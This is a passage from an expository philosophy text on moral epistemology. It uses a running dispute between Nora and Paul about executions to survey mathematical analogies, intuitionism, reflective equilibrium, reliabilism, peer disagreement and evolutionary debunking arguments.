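Mathematics also has questions that its accepted methods cannot settle, and the best known is about infinity. Two collections are the same size if we can pair off their members with none left over. By this test there are as many even numbers as whole numbers, because we can pair 1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6 and so on. In 1874 Georg Cantor proved that there are more real numbers, which correspond to the points on a line, than whole numbers. He later proposed the continuum hypothesis, the conjecture that no collection is larger than the whole numbers but smaller than the real numbers.

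Kurt Gödel showed in 1938 that the standard axioms of set theory, if consistent, cannot refute the continuum hypothesis, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that they cannot prove it either. Gödel described a model in which the axioms and the hypothesis are true, and Cohen described models in which the axioms are true and the hypothesis is false. Russell used a similar method to show that facts about deterrence don't entail Nora's verdict.

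Gödel believed that the continuum hypothesis was nevertheless true or false, and that mathematicians might find new axioms to decide it. If he was right, a question can have an answer that nobody can prove from currently accepted premises, and moral realists can say the same about the morality of executions. But other mathematicians and philosophers think the hypothesis is neither true nor false, so the example will not persuade someone who doubts that such questions can have answers.

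A more common objection is that the continuum hypothesis is an exception, because mathematicians agree about nearly everything else. Justin Clarke-Doane argues in *Morality and Mathematics* (2020) that this contrast with morality is misleading. Mathematicians agree about what follows from the standard axioms, just as moral philosophers can agree about what follows from utilitarianism. But people disagree about whether the axioms themselves are true. Some have rejected the axiom of choice, which says that for any collection of non-empty, non-overlapping sets, there is a set containing exactly one member of each. Others have rejected infinite sets altogether. If disagreement over first principles shows that there are no moral facts, it seems to show that there are no mathematical facts either.

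Most people would take this as a reason to distrust the argument against moral facts. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some able philosophers deny that there are mathematical facts, and they could accept the comparison and doubt both kinds of fact.

Clarke-Doane also finds an important difference between the fields. Euclid assumed that through a point not on a given line there is exactly one parallel. This is true in Euclidean geometry and false in hyperbolic geometry, where there are many. Once we ask which geometry fits physical space, there seems to be no further question about which is correct, and mathematicians can study both. The continuum hypothesis might be similar, because there may be many universes of sets, with the hypothesis true in some and false in others.

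In ethics, this solution doesn't settle what to do. Suppose executions have one property, wrongness-N, and lack another, wrongness-P. Nora and Paul could agree on this. But a governor with a death warrant could know that the execution would be wrong-N but not wrong-P and still have to decide whether to sign it. Clarke-Doane concludes that the question of what to do remains open however many moral facts we discover, and that it is not a question about facts.

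A realist can reply that only one of these properties matters, and that this is a further fact. She then needs a right answer where a mathematician can do without one. The comparison with mathematics therefore helps her against anyone who argues that a question has no answer merely because nobody can prove one, but it gives her no reason to think that Nora and Paul's question has one.

### Questions with no definite answer

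A realist could accept that some moral questions have no determinate answer and still insist that others do. Many non-moral questions also lack a determinate answer. A man with a little hair left may be neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald, because "bald" has no sharp boundary. Moral words may be vague in the same way. Values may also be impossible to compare precisely, as when someone chooses between a career that would do more good and one that would leave her more time with her children. Realists including David Brink, Nicholas Sturgeon and Shafer-Landau have used such ideas to explain some lasting disagreements.

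The fiercest moral disputes do not look like disputes over borderline cases. When people notice that a man is a borderline case of baldness, they usually shrug or say "sort of" rather than campaign against each other. If a moral question were indeterminate, we would expect thoughtful people to notice and stop being confident about it. We would also expect them to disagree mostly about cases in the middle of a range and to agree about the clear ones. But Nora and Paul disagree about the clearest case there could be, the execution of a sane adult who is certainly guilty of several murders.

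The idea that some values are incomparable fits their dispute somewhat better, because Nora cares most about not killing prisoners and Paul about saving victims. Perhaps no fact determines how much each consideration weighs, and both of them have mistaken their own weighting for the correct one. Yet Enoch points out that this gives the realist two mistakes to explain instead of one. If it is indeterminate whether executions are wrong, Nora is mistaken to think that they definitely are, and Paul is mistaken to think that they definitely are not. A realist who treats every lasting dispute this way will also have few determinate moral truths left to defend.

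### Do arguments from disagreement defeat themselves?

Philosophers disagree about moral realism and about arguments from disagreement at least as stubbornly as they disagree about ethics. Critics say these arguments are therefore self-defeating, much as the verification principle was.

The charge is most serious when the argument concludes that there are no facts. Brian Leiter, for example, argues that moral philosophers have failed for over two thousand years to agree on what makes acts right. In his view, the best explanation is that they accept whichever theory suits their psychological needs, and that there are no moral facts to prevent this. Sampson replies that philosophers have also failed to agree about the foundations of metaphysics, which studies what exists, and epistemology, which studies knowledge. Leiter is willing to say that there are no facts about those either. But his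 argument assumes that a lack of facts best explains lasting disagreement among experts. That assumption itself belongs to metaphysics or epistemology, so it isn't true if those subjects have no facts.

Leiter answers that the disagreement over his assumption is "of extremely recent vintage", so his argument doesn't yet apply to it. As Sampson notes, this only postpones the problem, because the argument will eventually count against itself unless philosophers come to accept the assumption.

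Other arguments conclude only that people lack moral knowledge. A sceptic might argue, for instance, that moral philosophers do not know whether abortion is permissible, because they have never been able to settle the question. But philosophers have not settled whether such disagreement rules out knowledge either, so by her own standard the sceptic does not know that her argument is sound. It might still be sound, since a premise can be true without anybody knowing it.

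Dixon (2021), in *Moral disagreement scepticism leveled*, tries to show that the sceptic's premise is false. Suppose the sceptic's argument is good and a philosopher accepts it because she understands it. Then she should know its conclusion, that philosophers don't know whether abortion is permissible. But many philosophers think they do know, so they disagree with her about that conclusion too. By the sceptic's own premise, she therefore doesn't know it. Dixon infers from this contradiction that the premise is false.

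The sceptic seems able to avoid the contradiction. Even a good argument does not give someone knowledge if she has strong evidence that she may have reasoned badly, such as a reliable friend telling her that she has taken a drug that impairs her reasoning. Dixon accepts this exception. The sceptic thinks that unresolved disagreement undermines knowledge in a similar way, so she can deny that the philosopher ever knew the conclusion. This is awkward for the sceptic, because she can't claim to know that her own view is true, but it does not refute that view.

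People who deny moral facts and people who deny moral knowledge can both give a better reply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that every argument from disagreement needs a further premise, which may apply to ethics but not to philosophy in general. Mackie's explanation is an example. People's opinions about monogamy plausibly depend on how their society lives, but their opinions about what makes one explanation better than another probably don't. The premise about access may also apply only to ethics. Moral facts are supposed to guide people's lives, so it would be odd if nobody could discover them, but not if some truths about explanation could never be discovered.

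Leiter can't easily use this reply, because he thinks that philosophers choose their metaphysics and epistemology to fit their moral commitments. Rowland may have trouble with it too. Sampson points out that Rowland relies on a claim about what perfectly rational people ought to believe when they disagree, and facts about what to believe are also supposed to guide people.

Mackie can use it, but his argument then depends heavily on the claim that ethics is special. A realist might think that we may be unable to know some moral facts, or that people's ways of life distort their view of moral facts, as their interests do. Such a realist can accept everything Mackie says about disagreement and still believe that Nora or Paul is right.

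## How can a moral belief be justified without proof or observation?

Nora or Paul may be right about executions even if neither can ever show it. But being right isn't enough for knowledge, because a lucky guess can be right too. Suppose Paul asks Nora for her reasons. She says that the state must not kill a prisoner to frighten other people. He asks why not, and she says that this treats the prisoner as a tool. He asks what is wrong with treating a murderer as a tool. He can ask for a reason for any answer she gives.

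Nora's reasons must go on forever, return to something she has already said, or stop at a claim for which she gives no reason. Nobody can complete an infinite series of reasons, a circle seems to assume what it should support, and a claim without a reason looks arbitrary. Sextus Empiricus used this regress against beliefs of every kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Skepticism* applies a version of it to moral beliefs. Facts about executions don't support Nora's verdict by themselves, and arguments that start from rationality alone seem to rely on a hidden moral assumption. So if she infers her verdict from other beliefs, at least one of them must be moral, and that belief needs justifying too. The sceptic concludes that nobody is justified in believing any moral claim.

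This argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion must reject a premise. Intuitionists and reliabilists deny that every justified belief needs support from another belief. Defenders of reflective equilibrium accept that beliefs need support, but think beliefs can support one another. Followers of Karl Popper deny that beliefs need justification at all.

### Claims that need no proof

The Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross thought that some moral beliefs can be justified without further reasons to support them. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, a chapter of his 1930 book, he argued that people have several basic duties, such as keeping promises, repairing wrongs, returning favours and not harming others. He called these duties prima facie because each counts in favour of an act, but other duties may outweigh it. He thought the principles behind them were self-evident, or "evident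 without any need of proof".

Russ Shafer-Landau defines a claim as self-evident if adequately understanding it and attentively considering it is enough to justify believing it. Such a claim need not be obvious. Bedke's *Intuitionism in Ethics* gives Robert Audi's example that a grandmother can give birth to her own grandchild. This may sound false until one realises that she could carry a child for her daughter, which takes a moment's thought but no new evidence. Some obvious claims, meanwhile, are not self-evident. It is obvious that a heavy object will fall when dropped, but merely understanding this gives nobody a reason to believe it. Sarah McGrath makes the same point about a moral claim. It is obviously wrong to encourage children to smoke, but someone who had never heard that smoking is harmful could fully understand the claim and have no reason to accept it.

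Ross compared moral principles to arithmetic. People find that two matches and two matches make four, and that the same is true of balls on a wire. By reflecting on such cases, they come to see that two and two must always make four. Similarly, they first see that they have a duty to keep particular promises, and later see that promises as such create duties.

Ross claimed much less certainty for verdicts on particular acts. Nearly every act has some features that count for it and others that count against it, and he knew of no general rule for weighing them. He thought the verdict was only a probable opinion, like a judgement of how beautiful a poem is. His view therefore helps Nora less than she might hope. She and Paul can both find it self-evident that killing someone counts against an act and that preventing murders counts in its favour, but they disagree about which counts for more,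 and Ross thought nobody could be certain about that.

Some recent intuitionists do not rely on self-evidence. The American philosopher Michael Huemer starts from a principle he calls phenomenal conservatism, which he states in *Moral Knowledge*, a chapter of his 2005 book on intuitionism. Under this principle, if something appears a certain way to a person, she has some justification for believing it is that way. If a wall looks white, people may believe it is white unless they have a reason to doubt it. Some claims also seem true when people think about them, without inferring them from anything else, and Huemer calls these appearances intuitions. In an online essay, also called *Moral Knowledge*, he gives examples such as the intuitions that it is wrong to kill a healthy patient for his organs and that one should prefer to cause less harm, other things being equal.

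An intuition is how something seems to a person, which can differ from what the person believes. In some optical illusions, one line looks longer than another even to people who have measured them and know they are equal. Similarly, as Bedke suggests, cutting up the healthy man in Room 306 may still seem wrong to many utilitarians who believe it would be right. Huemer uses this distinction to stop the regress. Paul can ask Nora what justifies her belief that the surgeon would act wrongly, but it makes little sense to ask what justifies the fact that it seems wrong to her.

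But people who disagree can each claim that their own view is self-evident. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, thought carefully about which moral claims were self-evident and included the claim that people are bound to aim at the good of all. Ross agreed that people have a duty to do good, but could not accept that it was their only duty. He imagined someone who can keep a promise that will bring one man 1,000 units of good, or break it and bring another man 1,001. If producing the most good is all that matters, and the two acts have no other effects, the person who made the promise should break it. Ross couldn't bring himself to believe this, despite "a very genuine attempt".

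Intuitionists have blamed stupidity, corruption and immaturity when people fail to see a self-evident truth, but none of these explains why Sidgwick and Ross disagreed about whether promises matter in themselves. For the highest certainty, Sidgwick required a claim to be clear, to survive careful reflection, to be consistent with other apparently self-evident claims, and not to be denied by other experts. Their views on promises fail the last condition, so neither view has this certainty.

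Walter Sinnott-Armstrong compares trusting one's own intuition in such a dispute to picking one thermometer from a box of a hundred, some of which are known to be faulty. Bedke thinks this overstates the problem, because people don't always have to stop trusting their eyes when somebody reports seeing something different. To separate reliable intuitions from faulty ones, Huemer (2008) proposes in *Revisionary intuitionism* that we be wary of those that culture, biology, self-interest or emotion may have distorted. He thinks abstract, formal intuitions often do best by this standard, such as the intuition that "better than" is transitive. But some philosophers would rather give up transitivity than accept the Repugnant Conclusion, and transitivity implies nothing about whether executions are wrong.

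### Adjusting principles and verdicts

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman thought that a circle of reasons need not be a bad one. Writing about logic in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), he said that people justify a particular inference by showing that it follows an accepted rule, and justify the rule by showing that it leads to inferences they accept. If a rule and an inference conflict, they give up whichever they are less willing to keep. John Rawls applied this idea to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called it the method of reflective equilibrium. Norman Daniels developed it further. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it, the method works roughly like this:

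1. Collect your considered judgements, which are the verdicts you reach when you are well informed, calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. Rawls also leaves out verdicts in which you have little confidence.
2. Look for principles that would account for these judgements and extend to new cases.
3. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, revise one of them. You may revise any judgement, however sure of it you were at the start.
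4. Consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from other subjects, such as psychology and economics.
5. Repeat until everything fits together.

Someone who skips the fourth step reaches a narrow equilibrium, which mostly makes her existing beliefs more consistent. Including that step leads toward a wide equilibrium, which people can only approach because nobody can consider every principle and argument.

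Suppose Alice believes that one should always save the greater number, but is also sure that a surgeon may not kill a healthy patient for his organs to save five others. She might change the principle to "Save the greater number unless this involves killing someone". This fits her verdict about the surgeon, but it forbids diverting a runaway trolley from five people towards one, which she thinks is permissible. So she tries "Save the greater number unless this involves using someone's death to do it". This fits both verdicts, because the surgeon needs the patient's organs, whereas diverting the trolley would save the five even if the man on the other track jumped clear. She might find further support for the new principle in a theory of what makes people's bodies their own.

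She can then apply the principle to new cases. It seems to forbid executing murderers as a deterrent, because the state would be using their deaths to save other people. If she supports such executions, she has to revise something again, perhaps by limiting the exception to innocent people.

Alice could instead keep her original principle and give up her verdict about the surgeon. Peter Singer offers a background theory that might help her. He argues that people react differently to pushing a man in front of a trolley and to diverting the trolley because our ancestors could kill by pushing but not by flipping a switch, and that this difference has no moral importance. If Alice thinks something similar explains her horror at the surgeon, she may stop treating that horror as evidence. But she will then have to accept other verdicts she used to reject, for example that the authorities may frame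 an innocent man to prevent a deadly riot.

She could also follow Ross and say that saving more people always counts in favour of an act, but that the duty not to kill is usually weightier. This lets her keep both verdicts, but she then has to decide how many lives, if any, would justify the killing.

Each of these positions could be made coherent, so Alice can't decide which to adopt by coherence alone. Rawls accepted that even one person might be able to reach more than one equilibrium.

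Richard Brandt, who had studied Hopi ethics, raised a more serious objection in 1979. He argued that people's confidence in their starting judgements is no reason to think them credible, so the method might only make their prejudices coherent. A slaveholder might coherently believe that only rational people should govern themselves, that the people he enslaves are not rational, and that slavery is therefore just.

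Defenders of the method can answer that a wide equilibrium must also fit what we know from other subjects. The slaveholder's belief about the people he enslaves is a false claim about psychology. Daniels adds that background theories need some support independent of the moral judgements they are used to defend. If the slaveholder's only reason for thinking enslaved people are irrational is that slavery would otherwise be unjust, this belief adds nothing to his case. If he has other reasons, evidence can undermine them.

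This answers the objection only where a prejudice depends on a factual mistake. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath imagine someone whose considered judgement is simply that people are morally required to kill at random. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a comparison with a scientist so committed to creationism that his findings are unreasonable even though he seems to follow scientific procedure. But a biologist can show the creationist fossils, and it is hard to say what would serve as similar evidence against the belief in random killing. Knight points out in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* that we have little choice but to rely on human judgement of some kind, since we can't derive moral principles from morally neutral facts. This is a good reason to use the method, but it doesn't give us reason to expect that the method will correct everyone.

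Sinnott-Armstrong also appeals to coherence to answer the regress, but only up to a point. According to *Pyrrhic Pyrrhonism* (2018), he thinks coherence can justify a moral belief against the alternatives that most people think need ruling out, which do not include the view that nothing is morally wrong. On his account, coherence might justify Nora's belief against Paul's without justifying it against an error theorist's.

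### Reliable ways of forming beliefs

A small child who sees a dog is justified in believing that a dog is there, even though she can't explain why her eyesight should be trusted. In 1979 the American philosopher Alvin Goldman explained this by proposing that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs. Reliabilists, as supporters of this view are called, therefore stop the regress with a fact about the believer rather than a further reason. If Nora forms her moral beliefs in a reliable way, they are justified whether or not she can answer Paul's questions.

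It is much easier to check whether eyesight is reliable than whether a way of making moral judgments is. The child can touch the dog and ask other people whether they see it too. To check how reliable it is to judge an act by imagining oneself in the place of everyone it affects, we would have to count how often this gives the right answer, so we would need a list of right answers found in some other way. Nora and Paul would disagree about that list, because she would count a verdict against executions as right and he would count it as wrong.

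We can sometimes detect unreliability without such a list. If the order in which philosophers read two cases changes their verdicts, at least some of those verdicts must be mistaken. But a consistent process may still be unreliable, like a clock that is always twenty minutes slow. Agreement between two independent ways of forming moral beliefs would be more reassuring, but people's sympathies and principles are often not independent, because they come from the same upbringing.

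Reliabilists can reply that nobody can check perception without using perception. Sayre-McCord similarly argues that in every field of knowledge, including physics and mathematics, people have to rely on some claims within the field to justify others. But people can check one sense against another, and they often discover mistakes about the physical world by acting on them, as when someone misjudges the height of a stair and trips, whereas a person may live comfortably with a false belief about justice for a lifetime.

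Sinnott-Armstrong uses doubts about reliability to restart the regress. He argues that many moral beliefs are biased or disputed, so many are probably false. If Nora has no reason to think that hers are reliably formed, they are unjustified. If she does have a reason, she can infer from it that they are likely to be true, so her justification depends on inference after all. Ballantyne and Thurow (2013), in *Moral Intuitionism Defeated?*, reply that a reason for dismissing a doubt doesn't have to become part of the justification. Suppose someone tells Nora that a wall looks red only because of a hidden red lamp, and then admits that he was joking. Her belief that the wall is red again rests on how it looks, not on his admission. That seems right, but Nora still needs some way to dismiss the doubts about her moral beliefs, and she can't rely on a similar admission to do so.

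### Criticism instead of justification

The Austrian-born philosopher Karl Popper thought it was a mistake to look for justification, because no theory is ever justified, even in physics. Scientists make conjectures, try to refute them, and keep the survivors until somebody finds something wrong with them. If Nora takes this approach, she only has to answer the objections that Paul actually raises, rather than find a last reason that supports all the others. Popper argued in a 1961 addition to *The Open Society and Its Enemies* that people can learn from their mistakes about moral standards as well as about facts.

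The British physicist David Deutsch applies this view to morality in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He accepts that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is", but points out that nobody can derive a scientific theory from observations either. In both fields, he says, we should look for explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that we can't change their details and still explain the same thing. An ancient Greek myth explained winter by the goddess Demeter's grief for her daughter, but another god with another grievance would have explained it just as well. The explanation that the earth's axis is tilted is much harder to vary, because a different tilt would produce different seasons.

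In science, a theory typically fails a test when an observation contradicts its predictions. Moral ideas can fail because they are inconsistent, as impossibility theorems show for some sets of principles. They can also fail because they depend on a bad explanation. Deutsch imagines an American slave writing a bestselling book. The book would not logically contradict the claim that Providence intended black people to be slaves, but it might ruin the explanation that made the claim seem reasonable to many people. Frederick Douglass actually published a very successful book in 1845, while he was still legally a slave.

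Two consistent people who agree on the facts can avoid both kinds of failure. Paul's principle can then fail only by conflicting with a moral verdict, and the conflict refutes it only if the verdict is correct. Ross thought that the convictions of thoughtful people are the data of ethics, and that we should reject one only if it conflicts with others that stand up better to reflection. Popper argued that observation reports in science can be mistaken too. He compared science to a building on piles driven into a swamp, deep enough to hold for now. But physicists nearly always agree about their instrument readings, while Nora would count Paul's approval of executions as a failed test of his principle and he would count it as a success.

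Critics also ask why surviving criticism should matter. If it makes a conjecture more likely to be true, it looks like a kind of justification. Otherwise, it is unclear why a governor with a death warrant should prefer a principle that has survived centuries of argument to a new one. Popper answered that it is rational to prefer the theory that has best withstood criticism, because we have nothing better to go on. This is sensible, but "rational" here seems to mean much of what "justified" meant before.

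### A sincere and consistent opponent

Hare's fanatic believes that debtors deserve to suffer, and would willingly go to prison if he fell into debt himself. Suppose he is sincere and consistent, and his view doesn't depend on a factual mistake. The four approaches differ in what they offer someone who wants to show he is wrong.

If a man finds it evident that debtors deserve to suffer, intuitionists can suggest that he hasn't considered the matter attentively, or that resentment has distorted his intuitions. If he calms down, thinks again and still finds it evident, they have little to add. On Huemer's principle, his belief may even be justified until he comes across a reason to doubt it.

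Reflective equilibrium provides more ways to argue with him, because any of his other beliefs might conflict with this one. We can ask him whether a farmer who borrowed money and then lost his crop in a flood also deserves to suffer, and how his answer fits with his views on blame. But he may answer every such question consistently. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon denies that we must then consider the man justified. We can look for the point where the man's reasoning diverged from ours and ask which of us made the better decision there. But we have to rely on our own moral judgement to answer that.

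Reliabilists can say that his belief is unjustified even though he could never discover this by reflection. If his way of judging what people deserve usually leads to false beliefs, his sincerity and consistency don't justify his belief. Most people may want to say this about him, but to show that his way of judging is unreliable, we would already need to know a good deal about what people deserve.

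A fallibilist would ask the fanatic why debtors deserve to suffer. If he has an explanation, it may turn out to be a bad one. If he has none, his view is easy to vary, because he could replace "debtors" with "tenants" without changing anything else. This is a real criticism, and supporters of the other approaches can use it too. But people who think suffering is bad also run out of explanations eventually, so a fallibilist must explain why they may stop there when the fanatic may not.

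None of the four approaches is guaranteed to refute Hare's fanatic, but that may be too much to ask of any account of justification. Bertrand Russell pointed out that the world could have begun five minutes ago, with people who "remember" a past that never happened. No observation could refute someone who consistently believed this, yet the rest of us are still justified in believing that last week happened. But hardly anybody believes Russell's story, and few people are like the fanatic. It is harder for Nora to dismiss Paul, who seems as thoughtful and well informed as she is.

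## Do evolution and disagreement among equals undermine moral knowledge?

A person can lose a justification she once had. Someone who reads the time from a station clock has good reason to believe it, until a porter tells her that the clock stopped yesterday. She may still be right about the time, but she needs a new reason to think so. Suppose Nora is justified in believing that executions are wrong, whether by intuition or by reflective equilibrium. Two discoveries might undermine her justification in the same way. One is that Paul, who is as thoughtful as she is, disagrees. The other is that evolution shaped people's moral feelings, perhaps in ways unrelated to moral truth.

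### When an equal disagrees

Philosophers call two people epistemic peers if they have equally good evidence and reason equally well about a question. Vavova (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism*, gives the standard example of two friends who split a restaurant bill. They have done this many times and usually get the same answer. When they haven't, each has been right equally often. Tonight one calculates that they owe $43 each, and the other gets $49. Nearly everyone agrees that both should become less confident in their answers.

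Sarah McGrath made a similar argument about ethics in 2008. Her principle, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is roughly that you don't know something if another person denies it and you have no more reason to suspect that he is mistaken than that you are. McGrath thinks many beliefs about hotly disputed subjects, such as capital punishment and eating meat, fail this test. If she is right, Nora may not know that executions are wrong, even if they are.

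McGrath's principle concerns knowledge, and conciliationists make a related claim about confidence. They think that someone who learns that a peer disagrees should drop her belief or hold it less firmly. Defenders of steadfastness think that she may sometimes stay as confident as before. Thomas Kelly, for example, argued in 2005 that what someone should believe depends on what the evidence supports. On his view, if Nora has weighed the arguments about executions correctly and Paul hasn't, her belief is more reasonable than his, however well matched they are in general.

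Conciliationists reply that Nora can't assume that she weighed the arguments correctly, because Paul feels just as sure that he did. In the restaurant, neither friend may say, "I got $43, and that's right, so you must have slipped up." One of them might be right, but anybody could use this reasoning to dismiss any opponent. Critics also argue that conciliationism undermines itself, since able philosophers reject it and its supporters therefore seem bound by their own view to give it up. Justin (2025), in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, defends the view and notes that somebody has already written its obituary. Both sides accept the verdict about the restaurant, but they disagree about what explains it, and so about whether it also applies to ethics.

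### Deciding who is a peer

Sometimes a disagreement is itself evidence that the other person is not a peer. In David Christensen's example, one friend says that they each owe $450, which is more than the whole bill. The other friend needn't become less confident in her own answer. Similarly, if almost every competent person rejects someone's view, McGrath takes this as a reason not to count him as a peer, whatever his qualifications. Her argument therefore doesn't undermine the belief that pain is bad, though error theorists deny it.

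Paul isn't a lone dissenter, but Nora might have another reason to discount his opinion. Adam Elga pointed out in 2007 that people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related questions too. If Nora thinks Paul is also wrong about prisons, war and self-defence, she can conclude that he is a poor judge of such matters. However, Paul can use the same reasoning to dismiss her, and a slaveholder could have used it to dismiss every abolitionist.

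Christensen's own rule seems to forbid this, because it requires people to set aside their disputed belief, and the reasoning behind it, when they judge how reliable an opponent is. Vavova accepts a rule of this kind but argues that following it also makes it harder to show that an opponent is a peer. Suppose that water is dripping from your office ceiling and you blame ice on the roof. If all you know about somebody is that he is human and disagrees, you have no reason to think he is as good a judge of leaks as you are, since for all you know he has never seen snow. Kieran Setiya imagines a stranger who agrees with us about everything outside ethics but thinks, for instance, that people should be utterly selfish. If we set aside all our moral beliefs, we have nothing left to show that he is a good judge of morality, so we needn't defer to him.

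McGrath's principle is harder to satisfy than Vavova's. Vavova says people must lower their confidence only if they have good reason to think an opponent is a peer. McGrath says they lack knowledge unless they have more reason to think the opponent is mistaken than to think they themselves are. When Nora knows almost nothing about an opponent, she may pass Vavova's test and fail McGrath's. McGrath's seems too strict here, because an anonymous note could be enough to destroy someone's knowledge. Such cases are common. Sticker (2017), in *Peer-Disagreement about Restaurant Bills and Abortion*, observes that people often don't know what their opponents in a moral dispute count as evidence.

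Other critics think we can show that some opponents are not peers. King (2011), in *McGrath on Moral Knowledge*, argues that the key premise of McGrath's argument lacks support and is probably false. *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* claims that supporters of marriage equality and gender equality can now reasonably deny that their opponents are peers on those issues. Slavery is an easier case because we don't have to assume that it is wrong to see that people who profited from it were poor judges of it.

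Nora knows of no such defect in Paul. Suppose he knows the same facts as she does, has nothing to gain from executions, and often changes his mind when someone shows him a mistake. She then has good reason, independent of their dispute, to consider him a peer. If conciliationism is true, she should be less confident. Vavova doesn't find this alarming. She compares it to being agnostic about how the universe began if we have no evidence, and thinks our evidence on questions such as the death penalty may be poor or our politics may bias us. On her view, conciliationism requires doubt mainly where we already had reason to doubt.

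### Could Nora easily have been wrong?

Paul's verdict might be a problem for Nora even if she never meets him. A true belief is not safe, and so on many accounts is not knowledge, if the method that produced it could easily have misled the believer. If Nora is right about executions but Paul used her method and came to the opposite conclusion, perhaps it could easily have misled her too.

This argument depends on what counts as the same method. The example of the woman who glances at the stopped clock at ten past eight shows that a method can be described too narrowly. If her method is "reading this clock at ten past eight", it could not have misled her, because the clock happens to be right then. To explain why she doesn't know the time, we have to describe her method as "reading this clock", which would have misled her at nine. But a description can also be too broad. An expert birdwatcher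 and a beginner both identify birds by looking at them. If that meant they used the same method, the beginner's mistakes would show that the expert can't recognise a hawk.

Nora's method might be "thinking carefully about cases and principles". Paul does that too, so her belief looks unsafe. Her method might instead be "thinking carefully and giving great weight to whether the state kills on purpose", which Paul doesn't do and which could hardly have led Nora to approve of executions. A realist may say that the second description picks out a moral skill that Paul lacks, as the beginner lacks the birdwatcher's, while a sceptic may say that it assumes Nora's conclusion, much like adding "at ten past eight". Birdwatchers can settle such a question by catching the bird. To settle it here, we would need to know how much it matters that the state kills on purpose, which is what Nora and Paul disagree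 about. Reliabilists face the same problem when they ask which process produced a belief.

It is also unclear what "easily" means. Nora might well have shared Paul's view if she had grown up in his family, but that alone doesn't show that she lacks knowledge. If she had grown up in the Middle Ages, she would have believed that the sun goes round the earth, yet she knows that it doesn't. A different childhood is a much larger change than reading two stories in a different order, which Schwitzgebel and Cushman found was enough to change many ethicists' verdicts. A verdict that unstable is unsafe on almost any way of describing methods, even if nobody disputes it.

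Some sceptics hope to extend the safety argument to every moral belief. They argue that if people form all their moral beliefs by one method, and that method leads them to conflicting beliefs about executions, we shouldn't trust it on anything. But a method can be safe for some questions and unsafe for others. People who multiply 387 by 46 in their heads often get different answers, but that doesn't make anyone's belief that two and two are four unsafe. To extend the argument to the belief that pain is bad, sceptics would have to show that people could easily have come to deny it.

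William Tolhurst argued in 1987 that the mere possibility of disagreement is enough to undermine moral beliefs, if we understand those beliefs as realists do. For any moral belief, he thought, there could be someone who shares all the believer's non-moral beliefs, reasons equally well and still denies it. If two people who are alike in every way that matters to justification can't be justified in contradictory beliefs, then no moral belief is justified. Tolhurst did not consider this argument conclusive. A realist can answer that the two people differ in their ability to recognise moral truth, but must then explain what that ability is.

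### Ten judges

So far Nora has had one opponent, but real disputes have many people on each side. Suppose ten people judge whether some practice is wrong. Each has a 60 percent chance of being right, they judge independently, and we have no other reason to favour either answer. Seven say it is wrong and three say it isn't.

If the majority is right, seven people got the answer right and three got it wrong. The probability of this particular pattern is 0.6⁷ × 0.4³, or about 0.00179. If the minority is right, the probability of the same pattern is 0.4⁷ × 0.6³, or about 0.00035. The odds are therefore about five to one that the majority is right, a probability of about 84 percent.

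Using odds is a shorter way to get this result. Each judge who says the practice is wrong multiplies the odds that it is wrong by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each who says it isn't divides them by 1.5. Three of the seven cancel out the three dissenters, and the remaining four give odds of 1.5⁴, or about 5.06 to 1. Only the margin matters, so a split of 52 to 48 would also give 84 percent. A split of one to one gives 50 percent, as conciliationists would expect when two peers disagree and neither has other evidence.

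Now suppose the seven all repeat what one teacher told them, and she also has a 60 percent chance of being right. They count as one judge against three, so the odds that the majority is right are 1.5 divided by 1.5³, or about 0.44 to 1, and the probability falls to about 31 percent. The table also shows the probability if the seven got their opinions from three or five independent sources, each as reliable as the teacher.

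| Independent sources behind the seven | Odds that the majority is right | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5.06 to 1 | 84% |
| 5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 3 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.44 to 1 | 31% |

If seventy more people learned the same opinion from the same teacher, the figure would still be 31 percent. One more person who reached that opinion independently would raise it to 40 percent. The teacher's students also add some evidence if they checked the teacher's reasoning and would have objected to a mistake, because then they are not just repeating what they were taught.

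This makes surveys hard to interpret. Suppose that 1,000 philosophers split roughly as those in the 2020 PhilPapers Survey did, with 750 against capital punishment and 180 for it. If they judged independently, and each had only a 51 percent chance of being right, the odds that capital punishment is wrong would be about eight billion to one. Nobody should be that confident, because philosophers read the same books, teach one another and mostly share the same politics, so their opinions amount to far fewer independent judgements than there are philosophers. Paul still can't ignore the majority against him, though Nora can't rely on its size alone.

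### Street's dilemma

People could all have the same source for some of their moral beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral epistemology lists helping others, returning favours and being loyal to one's family among the values that seem to be universal. If natural selection explains why nearly everyone accepts these values, their agreement may carry no more weight as evidence than one person's judgment. And if selection had nothing to do with moral truth, we have no reason to think that such judgments are right even 60 percent of the time.

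A debunking argument is an argument that a belief is unjustified because its causes had nothing to do with its truth. The best-known one about morality is in Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). Harman had explained a passer-by's verdict by her upbringing, and Street looks much further back, to evolution. She notes that people everywhere tend to think that they have a reason to do what helps them survive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that someone who harms others on purpose deserves punishment. Creatures that thought the opposite would have endangered themselves and attacked their young, so they would have left few descendants.

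Street thinks that natural selection acted on tendencies simpler than beliefs, such as a chimpanzee's inclination to groom another that has groomed it. She thinks these tendencies then influenced what people came to believe, but she doesn't claim that anyone inherits a belief such as "one ought to help those who help you". If humans had evolved to live like lions, she suggests, men might feel called on to kill other men's children, and women might not hold it against them. She admits that this biology is speculative, and asks what would follow if it is roughly right.

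Street argues that realists must say one of two things about how natural selection relates to the independent moral truths they believe in, and that neither is acceptable.

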